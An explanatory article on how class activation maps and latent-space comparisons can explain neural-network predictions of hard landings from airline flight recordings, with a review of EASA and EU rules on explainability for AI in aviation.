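# Explaining deep-learning predictions of flight safety: class activation maps and latent-space explanations

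## Flight recordings and the models that learn from them

Airliners record their speed, height, attitude, engine power and control positions once a second or faster. After landing, the airline downloads the recording and searches it for signs of unsafe flying. The standard search applies fixed rules, such as a limit on the force of a touchdown. Researchers have also trained neural networks on these recordings to recognise or predict hard landings and badly flown approaches, or to pick out flights that differ from the rest. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 studies that apply artificial intelligence to aviation safety, 21 of them on landing safety.

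A neural network outputs a number without a reason, and researchers use two families of methods to try to explain it. Class activation maps score each moment of a flight by how much it contributed to the network's output. Latent-space explanations examine how the network represents flights internally and which ones it places close together. Both depend on what the recordings contain, and on who labelled a given landing "hard" and how they decided.

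### What the recorder holds

An onboard acquisition unit collects the sensor signals and sends one stream to the crash-protected flight data recorder (the "black box") and another to the quick access recorder (QAR), according to the British regulator's handbook, *CAP 739* (2013). The QAR often stores more data and has a removable memory card or a wireless link, so that ground staff can collect the data routinely. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) put the number of QAR parameters at hundreds or thousands.

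A parameter is one recorded quantity. Some parameters vary continuously, like pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Others record the state of a switch, like the one in the main landing gear that changes when the wheels meet the ground. In the United States, the federal regulation *14 C.F.R. Appendix E to Part 125* requires recorders to sample vertical acceleration every 0.125 seconds, but pitch only every 0.25 seconds or every second, depending on the aeroplane. The peak in acceleration at touchdown is brief, so a recorder that samples too slowly can miss its highest value.

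To a network, a landing is a table with one row per time step and one column per parameter. The landing below is invented, but its shape follows a real one in Safety First's *Hard Landing*, from Airbus's safety magazine. In the real case the aircraft was above the glide path at 150 feet, two nose-down inputs followed, and the aircraft hit the runway descending at 1,260 feet a minute, with a vertical acceleration of 2.74 g. (An aircraft standing still registers 1 g.)

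| Seconds to touchdown | Height (ft) | Vertical speed (ft/min) | Pitch (degrees) | Control column | Vertical acceleration (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 112 | −750 | 2.5 | forward | 0.99 |
| 7 | 100 | −800 | 1.8 | forward | 0.96 |
| 6 | 85 | −900 | 1.2 | neutral | 0.96 |
| 5 | 70 | −950 | 1.0 | neutral | 0.99 |
| 4 | 54 | −950 | 1.1 | neutral | 1.01 |
| 3 | 39 | −900 | 1.5 | back | 1.03 |
| 2 | 24 | −850 | 2.6 | back | 1.04 |
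| 1 | 11 | −750 | 3.9 | back | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0 | −540 | 4.8 | back | 1.82 |

The pilot pushes the nose down about 100 feet above the ground, which steepens the descent. The flare, the pull that raises the nose and slows the descent just before touchdown, does not fully correct this. Research inputs are much larger than this example. In *Multi-Class Multiple Instance Learning for Predicting Precursors to Aviation Safety Events*, Bleu Laine, Puranik and colleagues (2021) represented each approach as a table of 81 rows and 58 columns, using public NASA recordings of one type of regional jet at one reading per second.

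### What counts as an event

Airlines call the routine analysis of these recordings flight data monitoring, and European rules require it for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg. Its main tool is exceedance detection, in which software scans each flight for parameters that pass pre-determined limits. The FAA, the United States regulator, defined such an occurrence as an event in its 2004 circular on monitoring programmes. The software often grades these events by severity. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* describes how staff then review them, typically every month, in a team that usually includes a current or recently retired pilot who can put the numbers in context.

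The rule for detecting a hard landing compares the highest vertical acceleration around touchdown with a limit, but sources differ on the limit. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Avoiding Hard Landings* (2004) found no universal definition of the term. *Hierarchical regression analysis of FOQA data to predict touchdown G* (Chan, Sharma and Wheeler, 2026) gives 1.75 g as the typical limit for a large airliner. For the Airbus A320, Fear of Landing's *Hard Landing Within Limits* lists 1.5, 1.6 and 1.75 g as events of low, medium and high severity, and 2.6 g as the manufacturer's hard-landing threshold. The invented landing, at 1.82 g, would thus be a high-severity event in A320 monitoring but still far below the manufacturer's threshold. This gap is deliberate, as European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Working Group B's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors*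 (2022) advises airlines to set monitoring limits well inside the structural ones so that they can see trends before damage occurs. Readers of a study on hard landings therefore need to know which limit it used.

A tail strike happens when the nose rises so far that the tail touches the runway. Manufacturers publish the pitch angle at which this occurs with the main landing gear fully compressed. Under the same guidance, airlines should subtract a margin from that angle and flag any lift-off or touchdown at a pitch above the result. The angle varies by aircraft type because it depends on the aircraft's geometry.

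Airlines specify the height by which an aircraft must be settled for landing, with its speed, flaps, landing gear and flight path all within limits. The rule flags an approach as unstable if any of these conditions fails between that height and touchdown. For example, the FAA's model event for late configuration checks that landing gear and landing flaps are in place at 500 feet above the runway. Its model event for high approach speed compares airspeed below 1,000 feet with the reference landing speed plus a margin that each airline sets.

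Such rules are easy to interpret because each alarm comes with a parameter, a limit and a time. They can also be used to correct human impressions. The accident summary *A320, Pristina Kosovo, 2017* reports that after an A320 touched down at 3.04 g, the crew accepted the captain's view that the landing had been a little hard but within limits, and nobody entered it in the technical log.

Exceedance detection finds only the kinds of events that someone has written a rule for. *Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational Data Using Deep Learning*, by Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler, lists this among the method's drawbacks, along with its complete reliance on expert knowledge. A fixed limit can also put nearly identical readings, such as 1.74 g and 1.76 g, in different categories, which is one reason airlines now keep measurements from all flights and watch for drift. Such monitoring can still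 miss problems. After a Boeing 767 suffered structural damage at Bristol, the British accident investigators' report, the AAIB's *Boeing 767-324, G-OOBK*, found that flight data monitoring had not picked up a high rate of hard landings on that runway. According to the CAA handbook, the data show an analyst what happened, but the analyst needs the context of the flight to understand why.

### Few events and expensive labels

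A network needs many examples of unsafe events to learn to detect them, but aviation produces few. Yiu and colleagues cite an industry rate of 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2024. Hard landings are more common but still a small minority. In the 182 Boeing 787 landings that Chan and colleagues studied, touchdowns averaged 1.27 g and the hardest was 1.88 g.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when the events to be detected are rare. If one landing in 500 is hard, a program that always answers "normal" is right 99.8% of the time but never detects a hard landing. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that raise an alarm. On approaches with too steep a path, Bleu Laine and colleagues reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.87, so roughly one alarm in five was false and the model missed about one event in eight.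 The task was easier because they kept only the most severe events and flights with no event, dropping the ambiguous cases in between.

Labels are also scarce. Someone has to mark which past flights contain an event, and Memarzadeh and colleagues describe expert labelling as so laborious that it is largely impractical. Bleu Laine and colleagues had no expert-checked labels and generated theirs with exceedance-type rules. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a network trained on such labels learns to reproduce the results of applying a threshold, and an explanation of its output can be a roundabout description of that threshold.

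### Three tasks

The simplest task is classifying a finished flight. The network takes the whole recording as input, including touchdown, and assigns it to a class such as "hard landing" or "normal". A rule can already do this for any event with a clear limit, so researchers are mostly interested in what the network used to classify the flight. The column that defines the event therefore has to be left out of the input.

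Prediction is harder because the input stops before the event. In the invented landing, a prediction made seven seconds before touchdown can use the push on the control column but none of the flare. How much those earlier moments can reveal is an open question. Chan and colleagues fitted a conventional regression to measurements such as wind, flare height and control inputs, some of them taken in the last moments before the wheels touched. It explained only 14% of the variation in touchdown force. A network that reads the full time series has more information to use, but this result gives reason not to expect much certainty.

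These two tasks are easy to confuse. Bleu Laine and colleagues describe their model as forecasting events, but its input runs from 20 nautical miles out to the point where the aircraft is 1,000 feet above touchdown, which is exactly where the two events they studied are flagged. They removed the speed parameters from the input because otherwise the model could have detected the high-speed event directly from the last row.

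Anomaly detection does not need event labels. The network learns what flights generally look like and scores each new one by how poorly it fits that pattern. This can reveal problems for which no rule exists, but it also produces many false alarms because an unusual flight is not necessarily unsafe. Memarzadeh and colleagues report low precision for their unsupervised model. Training it only on normal flights raised precision by 36.8 percentage points and recall by 27.3, but this required knowing beforehand which flights were normal.

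Most published systems analyse flights that have already landed. QAR data normally reach the analyst after the flight, and a model that "predicts" hard landings has usually been run on old recordings with the end cut off. Even NASA's prototype for live radar data, which Memarzadeh and colleagues demonstrate, scores the last 20 nautical miles only after receiving a message that the aircraft has landed. The CAA does mention equipment that analyses recordings on board during flight. Warning pilots would still require far stronger evidence than a model's performance on archived flights, because a false alarm at 100 feet is itself a hazard.

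### From a table to a score

Many of these networks begin with convolution filters. A filter is a short list of weights that slides down the table. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 detects changes in sink rate when applied to three successive vertical speeds of the invented landing. Over the first three rows, the result is 750 − 900 = −150, which means the descent is steepening. Over the rows at three, two and one seconds, it is 900 − 750 = +150, which means the descent is easing. In a real network, training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels as well as possible, and one filter usually covers several columns at once.

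Later layers combine the filter outputs into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum:

p(class) = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

If the logits are 2 for "hard" and −1 for "normal", softmax gives "hard" a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or about 0.95. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so it can be high because of evidence for "hard" or evidence against "normal". Softmax also forces the probabilities to add up to one. Because one approach can be both too fast and too steep, Bleu Laine and colleagues instead applied a sigmoid function to each logit separately, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

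Between the table and the logits, the network represents each flight as a list of numbers. These numbers are the flight's coordinates in what is called the latent space. Memarzadeh and colleagues used recordings of 19 variables over 160 seconds of approach, which would make 3,040 numbers at one reading per second, and their networks represented each approach with 256. A network treats flights that are close together in this space as similar, though a pilot might not.

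An autoencoder is a network that learns a latent space without event labels. One half compresses the input into the latent numbers, the other half rebuilds the input from them, and training reduces the difference between the input and the copy. Because there are too few latent numbers to store every detail, the network comes to rely on regularities that most flights share, and it reconstructs flights without them less accurately. The NASA team uses the squared difference between input and copy as its anomaly score, and flags an anomaly when the score exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations.

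### One landing, two explanations

Suppose a network receives the invented landing without its acceleration column and classifies it as hard with a probability of 0.95, and an analyst asks why.

One answer is an attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. A class activation map gives one score for each moment. For the invented landing, the scores might peak from eight to six seconds before touchdown, while a companion method that scores each parameter might single out the control column. The analyst then has specific seconds and a specific parameter to check against the recording, much as an exceedance rule would provide. But a high score is easily mistaken for evidence of a cause. Chan and colleagues found that touchdowns after a forward push close to the ground were on average only 0.08 g harder than those with a neutral control column. If the same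 held for the invented landing, the push would account for a small part of the difference between a typical 1.27 g and its 1.82 g, even if the map gave those seconds very high scores.

The other kind of explanation compares the landing with earlier flights. The analyst looks up the landing's nearest neighbours in latent space and might find nine flights, seven of them hard landings in which the descent steepened similarly below 100 feet. The comparison doesn't single out any one second of the landing, and the analyst has to work out what the neighbours share. But if colleagues have already investigated those flights, the analyst can use their findings.

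Landings can be grouped by similarity without a neural network. In *CurveCluster+*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) compared the curves of key parameters across 37,943 A320 flights, used expert knowledge to help sort hard landings into patterns, and recognised the right pattern with an overall accuracy of 92.99%. Their method then used the patterns to find risky flights among the normal ones, and needed only a few hard landings to do so. Because it compares the recorded curves directly, an analyst can see how two flights are alike, whereas similarity in a latent space depends on features the network has learned, which the analyst then has to interpret.

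## Why aviation asks for explanations and what its rules require

Before software may fly on an airliner, its makers have to show why each part of it is there. Engineers write down what the software must do, turn this into detailed requirements, write code to meet them, and keep records that link the code to the requirements and the requirements to tests. An inspector can then trace any piece of code back to the requirement it meets. The industry standard for this work is DO-178C. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that testing is only one part of verification under DO-178C, because tests alone cannot show that a program has no errors.

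A neural network has no such trace. Engineers can write a requirement such as "predict touchdowns above 1.75 g" and inspect the code that runs the network, but the network's behaviour comes from weights learned from past flights. No engineer chose these weights individually, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. Developers therefore tend to offer a test score instead, measured on held-out data (flights not used in training).

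### One failure in a billion hours

For airliners, designers aim at no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A test score cannot support a claim of that size, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a system fails at a true rate of p per hour and runs for n hours of testing. The chance that it gets through without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To rule out a failure rate of p per hour with 95% confidence, a test must run long enough that the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is 5% or less, which takes at least 3/p hours. If p is one in a billion, the test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Valentin and colleagues estimate that the industry operates roughly forty million commercial flights a year. If each lasted two hours, the whole industry would need more than 37 years to fly that many hours. By the same calculation,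 a network that classified 10,000 held-out landings without a mistake would only have shown that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

Makers of conventional software cannot test for three billion hours either. They combine tests with design reviews, formal analysis and tracing requirements to code. Much of that other evidence is missing for a neural network, so the safety case has to rely more on tests.

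The calculation also assumes that future flights will resemble the test flights. Held-out flights often share an airline, aircraft and airports with the training flights. An airline might, for example, use one runway where landings are often hard, as investigators found at Bristol. If the recordings include the aircraft's heading, a network could learn to predict a hard landing whenever an aircraft lines up with that runway, whatever the pilot does. The held-out flights include the same runway, so the test score stays high until the airline changes its routes. Valentin and colleagues note more generally that test data alone do not readily distinguish a network that has learned a sound mechanism from one that exploits a coincidence. An attribution that gave heading a high score would immediately raise the suspicion that the network relies on the runway, and this is the main technical argument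 for asking for explanations.

### What EASA asks for in place of the trace

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed answer to this problem. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) is guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning in safety-related systems. In it, EASA lists what such a company, called the applicant, "should" do. The list is a first set of objectives, which EASA says is not yet definitive guidance.

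EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of the trace. The applicant shows that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. EASA treats this as a precondition for explanation because it considers explaining a system impractical if nobody has confidence in its performance.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation that is suitable for an engineer may therefore not be suitable for a pilot.

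How much explanation a system needs depends partly on its AI level, which describes who decides and who acts:

- At Level 1, the person takes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 1A system adds to what the person perceives, while a Level 1B system helps the person choose what to do.
- At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. Person and system follow a fixed division of tasks at Level 2A, and can rearrange tasks between them at Level 2B.
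- At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or nobody at all (3B). Issue 02 contains no objectives for this level.

Aviation grades software by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). For now, EASA does not accept networks trained on labelled examples in functions graded A or B. It accepts networks trained without labels only in grade D, because the methods for assuring them are less mature. Neural networks therefore cannot currently be used in a function that has to meet the billion-hour target. An autoencoder that searches for unusual flights would face a stricter limit than a hard-landing classifier if an applicant sought approval for either as part of an aircraft system.

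### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA divides explainability by audience. Its "development and post-operations explainability" is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. They need details about the inside of the network at every AI level, and EASA expects the amount of detail to depend mainly on how much harm a failure could do.

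The applicant first lists these people and their expertise, then works out what each group needs explained. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours. The runway-heading shortcut would fail all three requirements.

The applicant then chooses and documents its methods. EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of a single output. Its examples for the whole model include pictures of what each filter responds to and the inputs that activate a filter most strongly. For single outputs, they include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered, and visualisations of the network's internal activity. These examples come from image recognition, and EASA offers them only as illustrations. A class activation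 map explains a single output, as does a list of a landing's nearest neighbours, though EASA's examples include nothing like the list. A study of what a latent variable encodes explains the whole model.

Several objectives under this heading can be met without explaining the network's reasoning. The applicant should have the system report its confidence in each output and should build in monitors that check whether the inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits. The limits on inputs come from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the applicant has shown that the network works. For a landing network, this domain might cover certain aircraft types, weights and winds.

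Finally, the applicant should provide a way to record the system's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events. Recording should start automatically, and if the system is on board an aircraft, the memory should survive a crash. Airlines can also use these records, and EASA mentions flight data monitoring as one way to collect them. An investigator with the recorded inputs and the same version of the network could compute a class activation map months after the flight.

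### Explanations for the person using the system

Operational explainability serves the end user, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. EASA applies "operational" to any activity in which people use the system, so an analyst at an airline's desk can also be an end user. At Level 1A, existing rules on the design of displays and controls are enough. From Level 1B upwards, explanations are a separate requirement, though Level 3B has no end user to receive them.

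EASA numbers its explainability objectives from EXP-01 to EXP-19. The table gives their substance.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | For whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | Identify who besides end users needs explanations, what they need, and which methods will meet the need | Engineers, authorities, investigators | During development |
| EXP-04 to 07 | Report confidence; monitor inputs, outputs and confidence against limits | Engineers and, through alerts, end users | During operation |
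| EXP-08 and 09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour | Designers, airline safety staff, investigators | Recorded in operation, used afterwards |
| EXP-10 to 12 | Decide which outputs need explaining; make explanations clear and useful for judging the output | End users | Decided in design, delivered in use |
| EXP-13 and 14 | Match the detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise; let users adjust it where the system allows | End users | Set in design or adjusted by the user |
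| EXP-15 and 16 | Fix when explanations appear; supply more on request | End users | Before, during or after a decision |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | End users | For every output that matters to the task |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train users to handle monitoring alerts; warn them of unsafe conditions | End users | Before operation, and in time to act |

Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight it gave to each factor, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. An attribution covers little beyond the weights. For example, a pilot who learns that "vertical speed, eight to six seconds before touchdown" had the highest score still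 does not know whether the network was trained on any landings in a strong crosswind.

Detailed explanations take attention to read, so EASA wants short ones when time is critical and allows fuller ones when the workload is low. It asks for information before any action that will affect how the flight proceeds, such as a system lowering the landing gear. In a time-critical situation, it considers a real-time explanation neither necessary nor beneficial. The explanation can come later, and part of it can be given beforehand in training, because pilots who have learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability.

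EASA also expects explanations to help build the end user's trust, along with other factors such as training and experience with the system. It adds that not every explanation will do so. An explanation that warns of a malfunction, for example, will not and should not raise a pilot's trust in the system.

EASA outlines how an applicant might comply with its requirements on the form, detail and timing of explanations, but it gives only one sentence and no method for EXP-17, which covers validity. This matters because an explanation can be clear, brief and timely and still misdescribe what the network computed, and neither a pilot nor an analyst could tell by looking at it.

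### Which of this is law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is legally binding, unlike the concept paper. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the Union's main aviation safety law, so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply through aviation's own rules. These requirements include record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and the Union has since postponed those for high-risk systems.

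EASA took its first step towards such rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-industry guide, the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The main change for explainability is in its legal standing. The guide says operational explainability moves from a concept paper into a draft specification on human-centred design, which applicants would have to meet if the proposal became law. EASA also told the training publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that certified systems may not continue learning in service, so an explanation that engineers checked at approval would still refer to the same network a year later.

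The proposal is a general framework that still has to be connected to the existing rules on aircraft, operations and air traffic. EASA planned a second notice to do this, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026. EASA's list of recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 included the 2025 notice but no second one.

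Alongside this rulemaking, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, it still separates explanations for end users from explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators. The essay also describes EASA as accepting that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and as relying on the declared operating conditions instead. An applicant would show that an output arose under conditions the system can handle, rather than tracing it to a requirement as a conventional applicant would.

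Outside the Union, Britain's regulator has addressed the same gap with a special condition, an extra requirement for features that the normal rules do not cover. According to the UK CAA's *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the reason is that the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately address AI explainability. In the United States, regulators and industry have been discussing a common standard. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, a joint committee presented SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), draft guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard is voluntary until a regulator accepts it as a way to meet its rules.

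### An analyst's tool and a crew's warning

Most of the networks in this field search recordings of finished flights, and the requirements for them may be light. EASA (2026) wrote in its paper for the September conference that a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that users can rely on it) if people verify its outputs fully and independently. If an organisation relies on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk.

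If an airline's analysts use a network to find hard landings, they can verify each alarm independently by reading the touchdown acceleration in the flight's recording. Checking only that the class activation map looks sensible is not independent verification, because the map comes from the same network as the alarm.

An analyst who checks only the alarms also never reviews the flights that raised none, and Bleu Laine and colleagues' model missed about one event in eight. These misses do little harm as long as the airline keeps running its exceedance rules, since the network can then only add to the events found with those rules. If the airline switched the rules off to save work, it would be assuming that flights without alarms had no events, and it could hardly claim that people fully verify the network's outputs.

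While the rules are still running, an explanation mainly saves the analyst time. It would matter more if the network also recommended retraining a pilot or changing a procedure, because the person deciding would need grounds for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. EASA places this kind of help with decisions at Level 1B.

An onboard network might warn the crew seven seconds before touchdown that a hard landing is likely. This network too would be at least Level 1B, because the crew has to decide whether to correct the descent, abandon the landing or carry on. The applicant must also assess what a wrong warning could cause. A false alarm at 100 feet might prompt an abrupt manoeuvre, and if the assessment put the function at grade A or B, EASA would not accept the network.

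At a lower grade, nearly the whole list of objectives applies. The system would have to monitor whether the aircraft and the weather fall within the conditions it was built for, report its confidence, and record its inputs and outputs in memory that survives a crash. The explanation requirement is harder to meet, because EXP-12 says the crew should be able to use the explanation to judge the warning, and nobody can study a map of attribution scores in seven seconds. A designer could put a single cause in the alert, such as the rate of descent, teach crews beforehand what triggers it, and supply the full explanation after landing. An earlier warning would leave more time for judgement, but the network would have less data from the landing and would probably be wrong more often.

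EASA allows designers to omit the explanation for a warning in time-critical situations. The crew then acts on the warning without examining it, so the warning has to be reliable enough to follow without an explanation.

### Whether approval needs explanations at all

If reliability is the deciding factor for the crew, it may be elsewhere too. On this view, an authority should ask for measured performance within declared conditions and for monitors that detect when the aircraft leaves them. An explanation doesn't lower the failure rate, and a plausible one may persuade people to accept a bad output. EASA's objectives partly reflect this view. Learning assurance comes first, and five of the nine objectives for development and post-operations explainability concern confidence and monitoring. EASA also accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box", and has separate measures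 for the risk that remains.

EASA nevertheless calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, and monitoring could miss a fault like the runway-heading shortcut. The heading is within its normal range, the network's confidence is high and its output looks ordinary, so no monitor raises an alarm. Valentin and colleagues describe the same gap in camera-based landing systems. An image can be well within the approved conditions, and several models can give matching outputs for it, even though the model has failed to find the features that matter. They propose monitoring the network's internal representations, but concede that the workings of a modern network cannot be fully explained. Accident investigators also need explanations, because an average error rate does not show why a system failed on a particular flight.

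The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in the air, in air traffic control and in maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks from those uses, including many that EASA's guidance would allow at lower grades.

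The strongest case for explanations is that they help find faults, particularly shortcuts that nobody suspected. A developer who already suspects a shortcut can test for it directly, for instance by removing the heading column and measuring how much the score drops. Explanations are much weaker as proof that a system is safe, because even a thousand sensible-looking maps do not establish an upper limit on how often the network fails. Their value for finding faults also depends on the objective for which EASA suggests no method. If a map does not reflect what the network computed, it could show a convincing peak at the flare and fail to reveal the heading shortcut.

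## How class activation maps find the decisive moments in a flight

In a network with suitable final layers, the logit for "hard" is an average of contributions from every moment of the flight. A class activation map lists these contributions before the network averages them, so it needs no second model and no approximation. But in a temporal convolutional network (TCN), the layers that produce the contributions carry information forward in time, so the meaning of a peak in the map depends on how far they carry it.

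### Filters that read only the past

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) described a simple TCN as an alternative to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time while keeping a memory of earlier steps. In one test, networks had to repeat ten digits from the start of a long sequence. The TCN reached 100% accuracy at every length they tried, while the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, fell below 20% on sequences of fewer than 50 steps. Researchers have since used TCNs to classify brain signals (*EEG-TCNet*, 2020) and to recognise when a driver intends to change lanes (*Lane Change Intention Recognition and Vehicle Status Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023).

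The filters of a TCN are causal, so the output at any moment uses only data from that moment and earlier. The earlier example filter, with weights −1, 0 and +1, gave −150 for the rows at eight, seven and six seconds before touchdown. A causal network stores this result at six seconds, the latest of the three rows, whereas an ordinary convolution would store it at seven seconds, the middle row. This one-second shift builds up from layer to layer.

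At the start of the recording, the filter has no earlier rows to read, so the network fills the gap with zeros. Developers usually rescale each parameter so that its average is zero, which makes the added rows look like a flight with every parameter at its average.

A filter that reads three neighbouring rows detects only quick changes. To cover longer periods, a TCN spaces out the rows that a filter reads. This spacing is the dilation, d. For a filter with three weights, the output is

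output(t) = f0 · x(t) + f1 · x(t − d) + f2 · x(t − 2d)

With a dilation of 2, the example filter compares the vertical speed four seconds before touchdown with the speed eight seconds before and gives −950 + 750 = −200, so the descent has steepened. With a dilation of 4, it compares the speed at touchdown with the speed eight seconds before and gives −540 + 750 = +210, so the descent has eased over the full eight seconds. In a real network, only the first layer reads the recorded parameters, and later layers apply their filters to the outputs of earlier ones.

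Bai and colleagues group the filters into residual blocks. Each block has two layers of convolution with the same dilation, and after each layer a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero. The block then adds its own input to the result:

block output = ReLU(input + result of the two convolutions)

Because of this shortcut, a block only has to learn a change to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. If the input has 58 columns and the block has 64 filters, a convolution of size 1 converts the input to 64 columns before the addition. The shortcut made training more stable and improved the final results in the three tasks where Bai and colleagues compared networks with and without it.

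### How far back one value reaches

In a convolution with k weights and dilation d, the oldest row that affects an output lies (k − 1)d steps earlier. A second convolution with the same dilation reads outputs that themselves reach back (k − 1)d steps, so the distance doubles. Each block therefore adds 2(k − 1)d steps. Counting the current step as well gives the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one value:

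R = 1 + 2(k − 1) × (sum of the dilations)

The dilation usually doubles from block to block. With filters of size 3, the receptive field grows as follows.

| Blocks | Dilation of the last block | Receptive field (steps) | At 1 reading per second | At 8 readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 13 s | 1.6 s |
| 3 | 4 | 29 | 29 s | 3.6 s |
| 4 | 8 | 61 | 61 s | 7.6 s |
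| 5 | 16 | 125 | 125 s | 15.6 s |

The last two columns matter because a developer might resample the whole table to eight readings per second to keep the brief peak in vertical acceleration. The four-block network would then cover less than eight seconds, and covering a minute again would take three more blocks.

The formula also depends on the design of the block. *TCNCA* (2023) gives a general version in which the number of convolutions per block can vary. With this version, eight convolutions of size 3 reach 61 steps when there are two per block, but 511 steps when each has its own block and dilation. *Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection* (2016) describes an earlier design whose filters use only two points, so its formula is different. A reader who sees the dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8 and assumes one convolution per block will calculate 31 steps for the example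 network, about half the true figure.

### Splitting the logit into moments

After the last block, the network has one series of outputs per filter. Write A_j(t) for the output of filter j at step t, and T for the number of steps. Global average pooling replaces each series by its mean, and the final layer multiplies each mean by a weight w_j for the class in question, adds the products and then adds a constant b, the bias:

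logit = b + sum over filters of w_j × (mean over time of A_j(t))

The weights do not change with time, so the order of the two operations can be swapped:

logit = b + mean over time of (sum over filters of w_j × A_j(t))

The expression in the last brackets is the class activation map, M(t). Its average plus the bias is exactly the logit, so each moment contributes M(t)/T.

Suppose a network has two filters and a recording has four steps. The first filter responds to a steepening descent and has a weight of 0.5 for "hard", and the second responds to a steady descent and has a weight of −0.25.

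| Step | A1 | A2 | 0.5 × A1 | −0.25 × A2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.3125 | 0.6875 |

The logit is 0.6875 before the bias, and step 4 contributes 2/4 = 0.5 of it. Step 1 counts against "hard". Both filters are active at step 2, but their contributions cancel, so the step scores zero. A zero in the map can therefore result from two strong, opposite pieces of evidence.

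Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the map for photographs, where it scores positions in the image. Their networks learned only from labels such as an object's name, not its location, but the maps located objects with an error of 37.1% on a standard test, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained with the locations. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to time series, scoring moments instead of positions. On one artificial dataset, the map for the first class was high where the curve dropped sharply, and the map for the third was high along a plateau in the middle.

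Like the labels on Zhou's photographs, which don't show where the object is, the label "hard landing" applies to a whole flight, and nobody marks the second at which it started to go wrong. *Few Labels are all you need* (2025) addresses a very similar problem outside aviation. A network learns to detect whether a household appliance was switched on at some point in an electricity-meter recording, and the map then helps to find when.

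Zhou and colleagues use a sum instead of the mean in their version of the formula. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018) do the same in *Deep learning for time series classification*, and say they leave out the denominator for simplicity. This changes nothing within one flight, but a sum gives longer recordings a larger total.

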